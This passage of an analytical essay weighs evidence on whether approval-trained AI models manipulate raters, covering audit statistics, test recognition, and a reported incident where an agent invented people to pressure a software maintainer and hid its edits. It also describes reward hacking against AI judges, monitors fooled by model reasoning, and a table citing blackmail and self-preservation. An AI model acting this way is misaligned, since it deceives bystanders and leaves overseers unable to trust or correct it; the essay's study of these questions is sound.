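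Anthropic's main behavioural audit has this weakness to some degree. In about 4,100 sessions, an AI investigator put Mythos 5.1 in awkward situations and an AI judge assessed what it did. Mythos 5 was the judge, and it shared the investigator role with a version of itself that had fewer safeguards. AI judges make such a large audit practical, but they may share blind spots with the model they are judging. A different test found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient towards bad behaviour when told that a Claude model was responsible, by about 0.1 points out of 10. A bias that small would not hide much, but it is a reason to want independent judges. Anthropic also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents in which models exceeded their limits.

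Work whose reward still depends on opinion, such as strategic advice, is the hardest to check against an independent answer. There may be no such answer for years, and experts may still disagree about it then. An audit that finds no problems in a model's programs is therefore weak evidence that its advice doesn't mislead people.

### No cases in 300 checks

If auditors check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no manipulation, the true rate could still be about 1%. Suppose a fraction p of all answers are manipulative and the auditors recognise every one they check. The chance of finding none in N checks is then (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p is 1% and N is 300. Statisticians often use 5% as the cutoff for attributing a result to chance, so by that standard 300 clean checks rule out rates above roughly 1%. More generally, the highest plausible rate after N checks with no cases is about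 3/N, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

A 1% rate of manipulation would matter for a popular chatbot, because a million of every 100 million answers it gave each day could be manipulative. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, auditors would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no manipulation. Someone who read 300 random answers would have a 97% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000.

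Auditors also miss some manipulative answers. If they recognise only half of the ones they read, 300 clean checks rule out rates above about 2%, not 1%. If they recognise a tenth, the limit is about 10%. More checks help detect rare manipulation, but if the manipulation fools auditors every time, only better evidence about each answer will help.

Companies can improve their chances of finding misbehaviour by testing the situations where it is most likely. Anthropic's auditors write scenarios that give a model opportunities to misbehave, which can reveal a habit that random checks would miss. However, the rate of misbehaviour in these scenarios doesn't show how often it happens in everyday use. Anthropic admits that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing. Its audit also does little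 testing of very long tasks or of models working together, and uses mostly English. If manipulation is rare or builds up slowly, the audit could easily miss it.

### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking, and this assumption is becoming harder to defend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Models may also recognise tests without saying so, and Anthropic found significant rates of this when it assessed the earlier Mythos 5. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

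A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. When peralice added a sentence telling Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark, its cheating rate on one task fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester whose prompt gave Fable 5.2 this clue would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five. One task is not enough to show how common the effect is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has reported signs of test awareness affecting a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but has said little about how much it changes the model's behaviour or in which direction.

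When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is ambiguous even if nothing else looks wrong. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 spent months of imagined time talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It declined to make the user's big decisions and kept recommending friends and a therapist. Readings of its internal activity suggested that it saw the conversation as a graded exercise, so the test can't show whether it would have been as kind to a real person.

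Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never manipulates anyone in those. If it manipulated no one in 300 tests, only the 30 it didn't recognise would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the rule of three, its manipulation rate in that situation could still be as high as about 10%.

Test recognition is less of a problem for audits of ordinary rated work. A model that manipulated raters to win approval would do it when it expected a rating, so realising it was being graded would not make it stop. To avoid detection, it would have to know which ratings auditors would check, and it could not know this while writing if they picked answers at random after the raters had judged them. It could still be more careful with questions that have checkable answers, which would again leave advice and other matters of opinion as the least examined work.

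### Which warnings lose support

The absence of reported large-scale manipulation counts heavily against some versions of the warnings and very little against others. The table applies the formula to four versions, using a false-alarm chance of 0.02 for each. The probabilities are guesses, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Version of the warning | Chance that the threshold has been passed | Chance that people would notice | What a 50% belief becomes |
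|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings makes most of today's models manipulate raters often and visibly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Models that know they are being graded try to mislead people, sometimes clumsily | 0.5 | 0.6 | 42% |
| Models that can advance frontier science on their own play the training game | 0.2 | 0.5 | 48% |
| AI cooperates until it is strong enough to win | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |

The claim in the top row does not appear in any of the original warnings, so its failure is only weak evidence against them. It does count against the expectation that chatbots trained with RLHF would be obvious manipulators by now. The claim in the second row loses some support because models now often think about graders, and many models from several companies have had chances to be caught manipulating raters.

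The lack of observed large-scale rater manipulation barely counts against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in the bottom row, because he predicted good behaviour from systems that are not yet strong enough to turn. For the same reason, it doesn't support his prediction either. It also can't show whether models are honest or hiding their manipulation perfectly, since we would observe none in either case.

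The table leaves out the incentive claim because that claim doesn't require a model to have a strategy. A model could get steadily better at having wrong answers approved without doing anything that a journalist or company would report as manipulation. Whether this is happening depends on the gap between how often raters approve a model's answers and how often those answers are correct, and the absence of reports is poor evidence about that gap.

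The estimate for Cotra's warning, in the third row, is the most likely to change soon. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers. Two months later, according to Help Net Security, the company said that Fable 5.2 had completed, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes that physicists had found too laborious to finish. Completing one calculation is much less than running a research programme. But if models start doing such work routinely and good audits still find no manipulation, the probabilities in her row will approach those in the top row, and the lack of manipulation will count heavily against her warning.

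## How each side has read partial confirmations

A partial confirmation is a finding in a current model that resembles part of what someone predicted, but at a smaller scale or without the predicted motive. People usually judge how close the resemblance is after seeing the result, so they can easily find what they expected. One way to check their reading is to ask what they would have said about the opposite result.

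### GPT-4 and human values

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, users found that it generally did what they meant, even when their literal words allowed something silly, and that it gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger more optimistic.

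Barnett distinguished understanding human values from specifying them and from caring about them. An AI understands them if it can tell what people would judge good or bad. Developers have specified them if they can consult a function that gives a reasonable verdict on any outcome. The AI cares about them if it acts on them. Barnett's argument was about specification. He did not accuse MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people, or claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone. An AI that merely understood values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gave its verdicts openly, so he argued that developers might soon be able to use a successor as an adequate "human value function".

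The three MIRI writers replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand people and had doubted only that it would care. Bensinger also asked what an AI's verdicts would add, since developers could already ask a human.

Both sides can quote older texts to support their view. In an early essay, Yudkowsky imagined a man who wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a device that grants the wish by throwing her out. Soares wrote in 2016, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a talk the next year, he compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron. A reference page from about 2017, which Barnett assumed Yudkowsky had written, suggested that a function that reads off what people truly value would probably solve "the whole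 problem".

But MIRI's research agenda, published years before GPT-4, also warned that an AI clever enough to work out its designers' goals would not necessarily adopt them. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky told a story much like Bostrom's about the AI that wants to please its sponsor. In Yudkowsky's story, an AI built to produce smiles works out that its programmers would object to its plan to alter people's brains, so it behaves reassuringly, and the programmers are delighted that it gets so many new moral problems right.

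These texts settle some of the dispute. MIRI's writers said beforehand that an AI's understanding of human values would not be enough, so GPT-4's understanding does not refute them. They also said that specifying values would be hard, so Barnett is right that getting an AI to care about them was not the only difficulty they raised. It is less clear how much of the whole problem they thought specification made up. Bensinger remembered it as a "smallish but nontrivial part", which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 page. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match humans at science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised another commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

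The two sides set different standards for solving the specification problem, so the texts can't settle whether GPT-4 comes close. Barnett's standard was a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, while the 2017 page's was one that captures people's true values "in all their glory", or nearly so. The difference matters once a powerful system searches for whatever the function scores highest. A judge who is right about 999 ordinary cases in 1,000 may still be wrong about the case that such a search turns up. Human raters have the same weakness, and replacing them with an AI doesn't remove it.

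Soares was also unmoved because GPT-4's answers didn't surprise him. He recalled talking to staff at an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 and predicting that language models would find moral questions no harder than other questions. A reader replied that GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so Soares could have changed his mind before making that prediction, whereas Barnett was asking about beliefs from as early as 2007. If Soares remembers correctly, he deserves credit for the later forecast, but any earlier forecast that failed should still count against him.

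If GPT-4 had followed instructions as literally as the broom, advocates could have cited the stories of the broom and the burning building as successful predictions. Its common sense must therefore count at least a little against the views behind those stories. But if GPT-4 had been hopeless at moral questions, skeptics could have blamed its poor grasp of language and waited for GPT-5. Anyone who would have done so should not treat its success on those questions as strong evidence against those views.

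GPT-4's fluency on moral questions bears on the warnings about manipulation mainly as evidence that it models people well. Barnett finds this encouraging because developers can consult the model's moral knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant would see the same knowledge as most of what a manipulator needs. Good moral answers don't settle whether a model is honest, because a model whose goal was to please its raters would also give them.

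A year later, Barnett said he had worded the post carelessly and restated his main point. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected an AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal to its logical extreme, but that language models usually act on what their users intend. This version is easier to test, because a later model could pursue a flawed goal to that extreme, which would be evidence against his claim.

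### Six kinds of misbehaviour

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by language models. They say the list is just what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives" that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is distinctly human. For example, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", it was naming itself after a human. They conclude that the list fits a theory of "human drives" better, and add that such behaviour is rare.

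S.K. found some of the behaviour stranger than they acknowledge. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok played Hitler after its instructions reportedly told it only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. A human could have written what Grok wrote, but hardly any human employee would have responded to that instruction by writing it.

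S.K. also doubts that ordinary human drives would be reassuring, since they did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. Barnett and colleagues argue that if people would accept superintelligent humans, they should accept AI systems that are morally similar to humans. Whether that follows depends on which humans the systems resemble and how much power they have.

Calling a behaviour human or alien doesn't reveal much about its cause. Language models learn from human writing and act through human language, so nearly anything they do wrong will resemble something a person has done. Both theories therefore predict the resemblance. For assessing the warnings, it matters more whether a model is imitating bad behaviour from text or has learned it because it was rewarded. The table gives plausible sources of each kind for the six items, though these are guesses.

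| Behaviour on the list | Possible source in human writing | Possible source in rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailing, scheming, writing self-copying malicious programs and leaving itself messages | Crime stories and science fiction | Indirect, if training favoured getting results by any means |
| Several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario Anthropic invented | Stories about machines that resist being switched off | None obvious |
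| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks | People's accounts of cutting corners | Direct: a cheat that passes the check earns full reward |
| Grok's antisemitism | Antisemitic posts online | None obvious |
| ChatGPT's flattery after an update | People flattering one another | Direct: users liked it, and their ratings were part of the reward |
| Models driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | Role-play and mystical writing | Partial: people tend to approve of agreement |

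If a model only imitates manipulation, it should use methods that people have written about, mainly when a prompt resembles the stories those methods come from. Developers could reduce the problem by removing such text from the training data or by training the model to play a better character. The model would have no particular tendency to target raters.

If a model manipulates people because manipulation has earned it reward, training should make the manipulation more frequent, more skilful and better adapted to whoever gives the reward. The model could also find methods that nobody has described. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit simulated users who liked red, and it is unlikely to have learned this from fiction. Changing the rewards might greatly reduce this kind of manipulation, whereas removing stories about liars from the training data would do little.

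The two causes can also work together. A model may first flatter users because people flatter one another in its training text, and then do so more often because raters approve. So even if a behaviour came from human text, reward training may also have contributed to it. Only the behaviours that rewards could plausibly have produced are much evidence for or against the incentive claim, and the flattery is the most direct evidence. Grok's outburst is mainly evidence that a small change in instructions can have large, unwelcome effects.

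The list is also weaker evidence if the behaviour is rare. If one conversation in ten million went badly wrong, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce ten shocking stories daily, so a list like this is compatible with almost any theory. But this objection applies only to isolated cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated regularly, and the ChatGPT update changed how the model treated its users in general.

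Yudkowsky and Soares argue that language models are "noisy sources of evidence" because companies train them to sound friendly. If models had done none of these things, they could have used this argument to discount that result, even though they count misbehaviour as evidence for their view. Treating the two differently is partly justified, because behaviour that appears despite training is more informative than behaviour the company trained directly. Good behaviour should therefore get less weight, but it should still count as evidence.

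Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, treat millions of uneventful conversations as direct evidence against the theory, and bad episodes as rare and merely human. Yudkowsky and Soares had pointed out that models act in very strange, alien-looking ways when people give them bizarre inputs designed to defeat their training. Barnett and colleagues reply that this shows little about superintelligent systems, which they see no reason to think will face such inputs. That may be true, but together the two arguments leave almost no misbehaviour that could support the other side.

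### The maintainer who said no

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven models a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network, where they worked as agents, using software tools over many steps without supervision. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

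In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real, public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not explicitly forbidden it either, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI had also deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In several runs, a set-up mistake made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules. But in some runs, the agent exceeded its limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise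 properly.

This supports the propensity claim, that systems will manipulate people unasked, at least during a difficult break-in exercise. It gives little support to the capability claim, because a careful person saw through the attempt. It doesn't directly test the incentive claim, because the maintainer was not a rater and the model was not in training. As for concealment, the agent tried to cover its tracks, and AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

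Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two different reactions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. She sees the behaviour as a continuation of the shortcuts that learning systems have always found, and worries more about people who deliberately give agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, wants people to take the incident extremely seriously. He argues that companies still can't prevent such behaviour, even though they have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to do so.

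Mitchell's point explains why the agent tried to break into something, but not why it tried to deceive a bystander. A locksmith hired to test the locks on one house should not trick the neighbours into handing over their keys. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the conditions of AISI's tests do not reflect ordinary use.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, describes this kind of incident as "genie behavior". The description raises Barnett's dispute with MIRI again, because the agent pursued its task past limits that its operators had taken for granted. Researchers could investigate whether the agent understood those limits.

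In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. Even after 16 edits, it attacked in every sample when left to continue the task. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

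Here a model could give the right verdict and act against it, which is the gap between understanding and caring that MIRI's writers had described. Barnett had not denied that such a gap was possible, but the results also complicate his idea of consulting a model about values. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such files too. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the model was biased towards finishing its task.

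A separate copy of a model may be better at judging whether a system is real. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models had reached real systems during tests. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the results of its actions one at a time, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy that had done the task.

Anthropic also withdrew its earlier, milder reading of three of these incidents. In July it had said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' statements about their beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. One of its new automated monitors would similarly have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. This resembles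 rater manipulation, but the overseer was a program and there is no evidence that the model was trying to fool it.

It is hard to tell whether Mythos 5 was imitating people or doing what training had rewarded. People have long used false identities to pressure gatekeepers, and a model could easily have read about this. Its persistence looks more like a product of training that rewards finishing tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but call their evidence relatively indirect. Anthropic found the same biased reasoning in its training records, but it did not become more frequent as training went on. This suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward such reasoning, though they may have done too little to remove it.

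### Reading the newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of samples. The newer Claude models did so far less often, with Opus 5 at 1%, Mythos 5.1 at 0.3% and Opus 5.5 at 0%. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a similar contrast when Anthropic reran the incident, with 83% for Mythos 5 and between 0% and 13% for three other models.

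A skeptic can call this an ordinary fault that the company fixed within months. An advocate can reply that the newer Claude models suspected a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended) more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. OpenAI's models got worse, going from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra usually said that the results of its actions were fabricated, so a skeptic can reply that it knew no one would get hurt.

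Each side thus had an explanation for whichever result it disliked. If the newer Claude models had attacked more often, advocates could have said that more capable models are more dangerous, while skeptics could have said that the models recognised the simulation as unrealistic. Likewise, in the original incident, if the maintainer had approved the code, skeptics could have blamed a careless reviewer and a permissive test. If no agent had misbehaved, advocates could have said that the models were too weak or had recognised the exercise as a test.

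Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 produced such output while targeting a real person, so the recommendation makes sense as a safety rule. Ignoring a real fault can be far worse than investigating a false alarm. But someone scoring a theory has to estimate how likely the behaviour was under each rival view, including the chance that the model would have acted differently outside a simulation.

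### Counting only one kind of result

Advocates can become far too confident if they count only misbehaviour, and so can skeptics if they count only good behaviour. Suppose models misbehave on a test 40% of the time if the warnings are right and 20% of the time if they are wrong. Each case of misbehaviour then doubles the odds that the warnings are right, and each case of good behaviour cuts them by a quarter. If ten independent tests produce five cases of each, the odds should rise about 7.6-fold. An advocate who counts only the misbehaviour would raise them 32-fold, and a skeptic who counts only the good behaviour would cut them by about three quarters.

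| What someone who starts at 50% counts | Resulting belief in the warnings |
|---|---|
| Only the misbehaviour | 97% |
| Only the good behaviour | 19% |
| Everything | 88% |

The two partial counts differ by 78 points, although both people saw the same ten results and agreed on how informative each one was. The full count favours the advocate here because models misbehaved in half the tests, more often than either view predicted. If models had misbehaved in one of the ten tests, the full count would have given only 13%.

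Misbehaviour can reasonably count for more than good behaviour, as it does in this example. But if a test almost forces a model to misbehave, restraint is more informative. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs in AISI's test. Skeptics who think the permissive set-up made deception nearly inevitable have to explain those 34 runs, and so do advocates who think the model will deceive people whenever this would help.

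## What observations would tell the positions apart

An observation can help decide between advocates and skeptics only if they would have given it different probabilities beforehand. Suppose advocates give a 60% chance that next year's models will get more wrong answers past their raters than this year's do, and skeptics give it 15%. An increase would multiply the odds that the advocates are right by 0.60/0.15, or 4. If there were no increase, the odds would be multiplied by 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47. Someone who thought the advocates had a 50% chance of being right would move to 80% in the first case and 32% in the second. If the skeptics had said 55%, an increase would have multiplied the odds by only about 1.09, even though the advocates had predicted it.

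Dramatic observations, such as a company catching a model in an elaborate plot against its raters, can be poor tests. They are unlikely on either view, so their absence barely changes the odds. People usually learn more from an ordinary measurement whose likely result differs between the two views.

The table lists possible results of five such tests. The probabilities are guesses at what a typical advocate and a typical skeptic would say. The last two columns show how much each outcome multiplies the odds that the advocates are right.

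| Possible result | Advocates | Skeptics | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raters accept a larger share of wrong answers as the models trained on their approval become more capable | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 2. A model that has read much less about people gets fewer wrong answers past raters than an equally able one | 65% | 35% | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| 3. Held to human speed and message length, a newer AI clearly beats trained persuaders | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
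| 4. Training on approval produces a tactic that works and that nobody had described | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
| 5. A correction that worked in one model fails in a more capable successor | 60% | 25% | 2.4 | 0.53 |

If the tests were independent, the odds would rise about 150-fold if all five results appeared and fall about 18-fold if none did. The real changes would be smaller because the tests overlap. For example, a panel of unusually careless raters could affect several at once.

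### Better models, same raters

Researchers could repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment with a series of increasingly capable models. They would recruit raters in the same way each time, give them the same tasks and time limits, and train each model on their approval. As in the original study, they would also train a copy of each model on correct answers for comparison. This time, though, they would have to give the models each problem in full. When Chandna and colleagues gave their model whole passages, each training run used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and the team had to wait days for access to them. A full series would cost much more, mainly because of the human raters.

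The share of wrong answers that raters accept is a more useful measure than the approval–correctness gap, which can be misleading on its own. Suppose an older model gets half its answers right, and raters accept 40% of its wrong answers and reject 10% of its correct ones. Raters then approve 65% of its answers overall, so the gap is 15 points. A newer model gets 80% right, and raters accept 70% of its wrong answers and again reject 10% of its correct ones. They approve 86% overall, so the gap has shrunk to 6 points, although the raters have become much worse at catching mistakes.

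Cotra's argument implies that this share should rise, because a more capable model can find more ways to make a wrong answer look right. Skeptics should expect it to stay flat or fall, since they think a model that is good at the task can usually earn approval honestly.

The main confound is that a better model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where wrong answers would fool more raters whichever model gave them. Researchers can control for this by comparing models only on questions they all got wrong, but the strongest models may get too few wrong. Raters also change over time, and people who use chatbots every day may learn to distrust fluent answers or may stop checking them.

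Experiments with AI judges in place of human raters already provide some evidence. An early study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), measured judges' accuracy as the ability gap between them and the stronger models widened. It did not train the stronger models to persuade the judges, so it could show how hard checking is, but not how rewarding a model for approval changes it.

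Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a Gemini model for persuading a fixed, weaker Gemini judge that its answers to competition-style mathematics problems were correct. The trained model started slightly below the judge's level at the task and soon passed it. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to declare problems flawed and to insert fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it faster.

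This looks like what advocates expect, but the judge may have failed either because the model had become better than it or simply because it was a poor judge. If the ability gap caused the failure, human raters will do worse with every new model, whereas good raters might hold steady for a long time if the cause was the judge's own quality. Weakening the judge can't show which explanation is right, because it widens the gap and lowers the judge's quality at once.

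Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by pairing two small models with judges of various sizes, 12 pairings in all, on school mathematics problems. One judge accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers before training and 91% after it, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In no pairing did average accuracy ever rise by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the larger one improved by about 5 points, so the judges' approval was at least partly to blame for its lack of progress. (The smaller model barely improved with either reward.)

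Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end. In a comparison Wang planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its model failed 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what one would expect if the size of the lead determined how quickly judges fail. That is mildly encouraging for skeptics. But Wang says 12 pairings are too few to separate the explanations formally, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, while the worrying case is a judge smaller than its model.

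The answer may also depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a checker's lead in ability had almost no relation to how well it identified wrong answers. On open-ended trivia questions, stronger checkers did better. The judging procedure can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training against three AI judges raised the share of wrong answers that got past all of them from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. A fourth judge not used in the training was fooled even more often. But a judge that committed to its own answer first accepted only about 1% of wrong answers. A repeat of the test on people would therefore also have to control whether raters solve the problem before judging, since doing so could change their judgments. But raters couldn't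 solve many of the tasks that worry advocates at all.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction but also increased the amount of misleading language. On questions about politics, for example, empty rhetoric increased by about 6%. The study compared models before and after training, so it doesn't show whether the problem grows with capability. Testing that would still require a series of models of increasing capability and a panel of people.

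### Models that have read less about people

Kumar and Garrabrant's claim, that a system with a good model of people is close to being a manipulator, is hard to test by comparing existing models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing him to another room, while an older GPT-3 model failed to use deception even in simple scenarios. But the two models differed in size, training data and training method, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

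Researchers could train two models from scratch, giving one far fewer novels, conversations, psychology books and advice columns, and more mathematics and natural science in their place. After checking that the models were equally good at a task such as programming, the researchers would train both on the same raters' approval and compare how many faulty programs each model got the raters to accept.

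Others have already used this design for different subjects. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in what had been filtered out of their data, so differences in ability could be attributed to the filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text word by word instead of document by document. Its largest filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power as unfiltered models to reach the same level in medicine, and filtering worked better on larger models. Anthropic has tried filtering out information that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

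None of these projects removed text about people, which would be much harder. A developer can discard a chapter on kidney disease without losing much else, but almost all writing involves people. The closest precedent may be *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which removed discussion of AI. The benefits of filtering shrank after the later stages of training, and the same could happen here if a model learns about people from its raters.

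Kumar and Garrabrant's argument implies that the filtered model should mislead raters less. A skeptic who thinks a model of humans makes little difference should expect both models to mislead raters about equally. Wen and colleagues' programming model gives the skeptic some support, since it got more faulty programs past people without being trained on their ratings.

Advocates disagree about this test. Byrnes thinks language models behave decently because they imitate people, so he might expect a model with less human text and more reward training to be more ruthless. Cotra could accept either result, because in her story Alex learns what evaluators like from the ratings themselves. Finding no difference would therefore weaken Kumar and Garrabrant's claim about design but hardly affect the claim that training on approval rewards manipulation.

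A filtered model might also get fewer faulty programs accepted because it explained all its programs badly. Researchers would notice this if raters also rejected more of its correct programs. They should then train the model to write clearly and repeat the comparison, although writing clearly for someone requires knowing something about them.

### Persuasion at typing speed

In 2026, an AI restricted to roughly human speed and message length did no better than coached debaters. The natural next step is to repeat that experiment with each new generation of models. Those who expect superhuman manipulation should expect an AI to eventually outperform coached debaters under the same restrictions, because they think AI's skill at influencing people will keep improving. Those who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are close to the limit should expect new models to keep doing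 no better.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models only loosely followed instructions about message length, so every day they adjusted each model's target to bring its average back towards the debaters'. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 halfway through the study, they would ask it for 42 words from then on. The models' messages therefore matched the debaters' in average length, though individual messages could still be longer or shorter.

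Even with the restriction, the AI said more than the coached debaters. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns to their 4.7, so it wrote roughly 350 words per conversation to their 280. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters' figures imply that they made between four and five. The AI was still no more persuasive, so the comparison shows no sign of hidden skill, and if anything the debaters were more persuasive per claim.

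A stricter test would also hold the number of turns and claims equal and let the AI choose its own approach, since the researchers had told it to rely on information. If the AI then won by a clear margin, volume could not be the reason. A tie would be harder to interpret, because companies train their models to avoid manipulative tactics, and the result might reflect that training instead of a limit on skill. Running the test on a version of the model without that training would help separate the two explanations, provided the topics were harmless.

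This test measures a general ability to change minds, so it bears only indirectly on raters. The limits that make the comparison fair also remove the advantage a model would have over a rater in practice, because a rater reading a long report isn't waiting for someone to type.

### Tactics nobody has described

A model that learns from reward might discover ways to mislead people that nobody has written about. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo, which had trained on human games and then by playing itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move it estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. Persuasion may be less open to such discoveries, because AlphaGo could practice on millions of games simulated with the exact rules, and nobody can simulate a human rater exactly.

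Researchers who look for manipulation usually start from a list of tactics. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, searched for eight, so their results would not have included any others. Researchers could instead ask experts in fraud, advertising and rhetoric whether they recognise what a model is doing, but the tactic that would matter most to Yudkowsky is one that these experts wouldn't recognise even when they saw it.

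Researchers might still be able to detect a manipulation technique they don't recognize. They could measure how often raters accept wrong answers with familiar features, such as length, confidence, flattery and invented evidence, and use this to predict how often raters should accept wrong answers from a model trained on approval. If the prediction is 40% and raters accept 60%, something the researchers haven't measured is persuading them. The researchers could look for it by changing one part of the answers at a time, then add what they find to new answers to see whether it works on other raters.

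Skeptics should expect familiar features to explain nearly everything, as the number of claims nearly did in the persuasion experiments. Advocates don't have to expect a new tactic soon, because ordinary ones work well enough on a hurried rater. So failing to find a new tactic would do little to weaken the advocates' position, but clearly finding one would be the most informative of the five results.

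It would be hard to establish that a model had invented a new tactic, as the case of Kenton and colleagues' model shows. The model began impersonating its judge. No human debater would expect to win by writing "The judge is convinced" in the middle of a speech. But people had been hiding false instructions in text to trick language models for years, so the model could have read about something similar. The trick may also depend on a weakness peculiar to language models, which can confuse the text they are judging with their own reasoning. Nobody can prove that a tactic is absent from trillions of words of training text, so claims of novelty should rest on a thorough search, and skeptics should say in advance how thorough it must be.

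### Whether corrections last

Barnett and colleagues expect developers' fixes to keep working as models become more intelligent, and Yudkowsky does not. To test this, researchers would choose a fault such as flattery and find a training method that removes it from one model. They would then apply the same method unchanged to each more capable successor and measure the fault with tests the developers had never seen.

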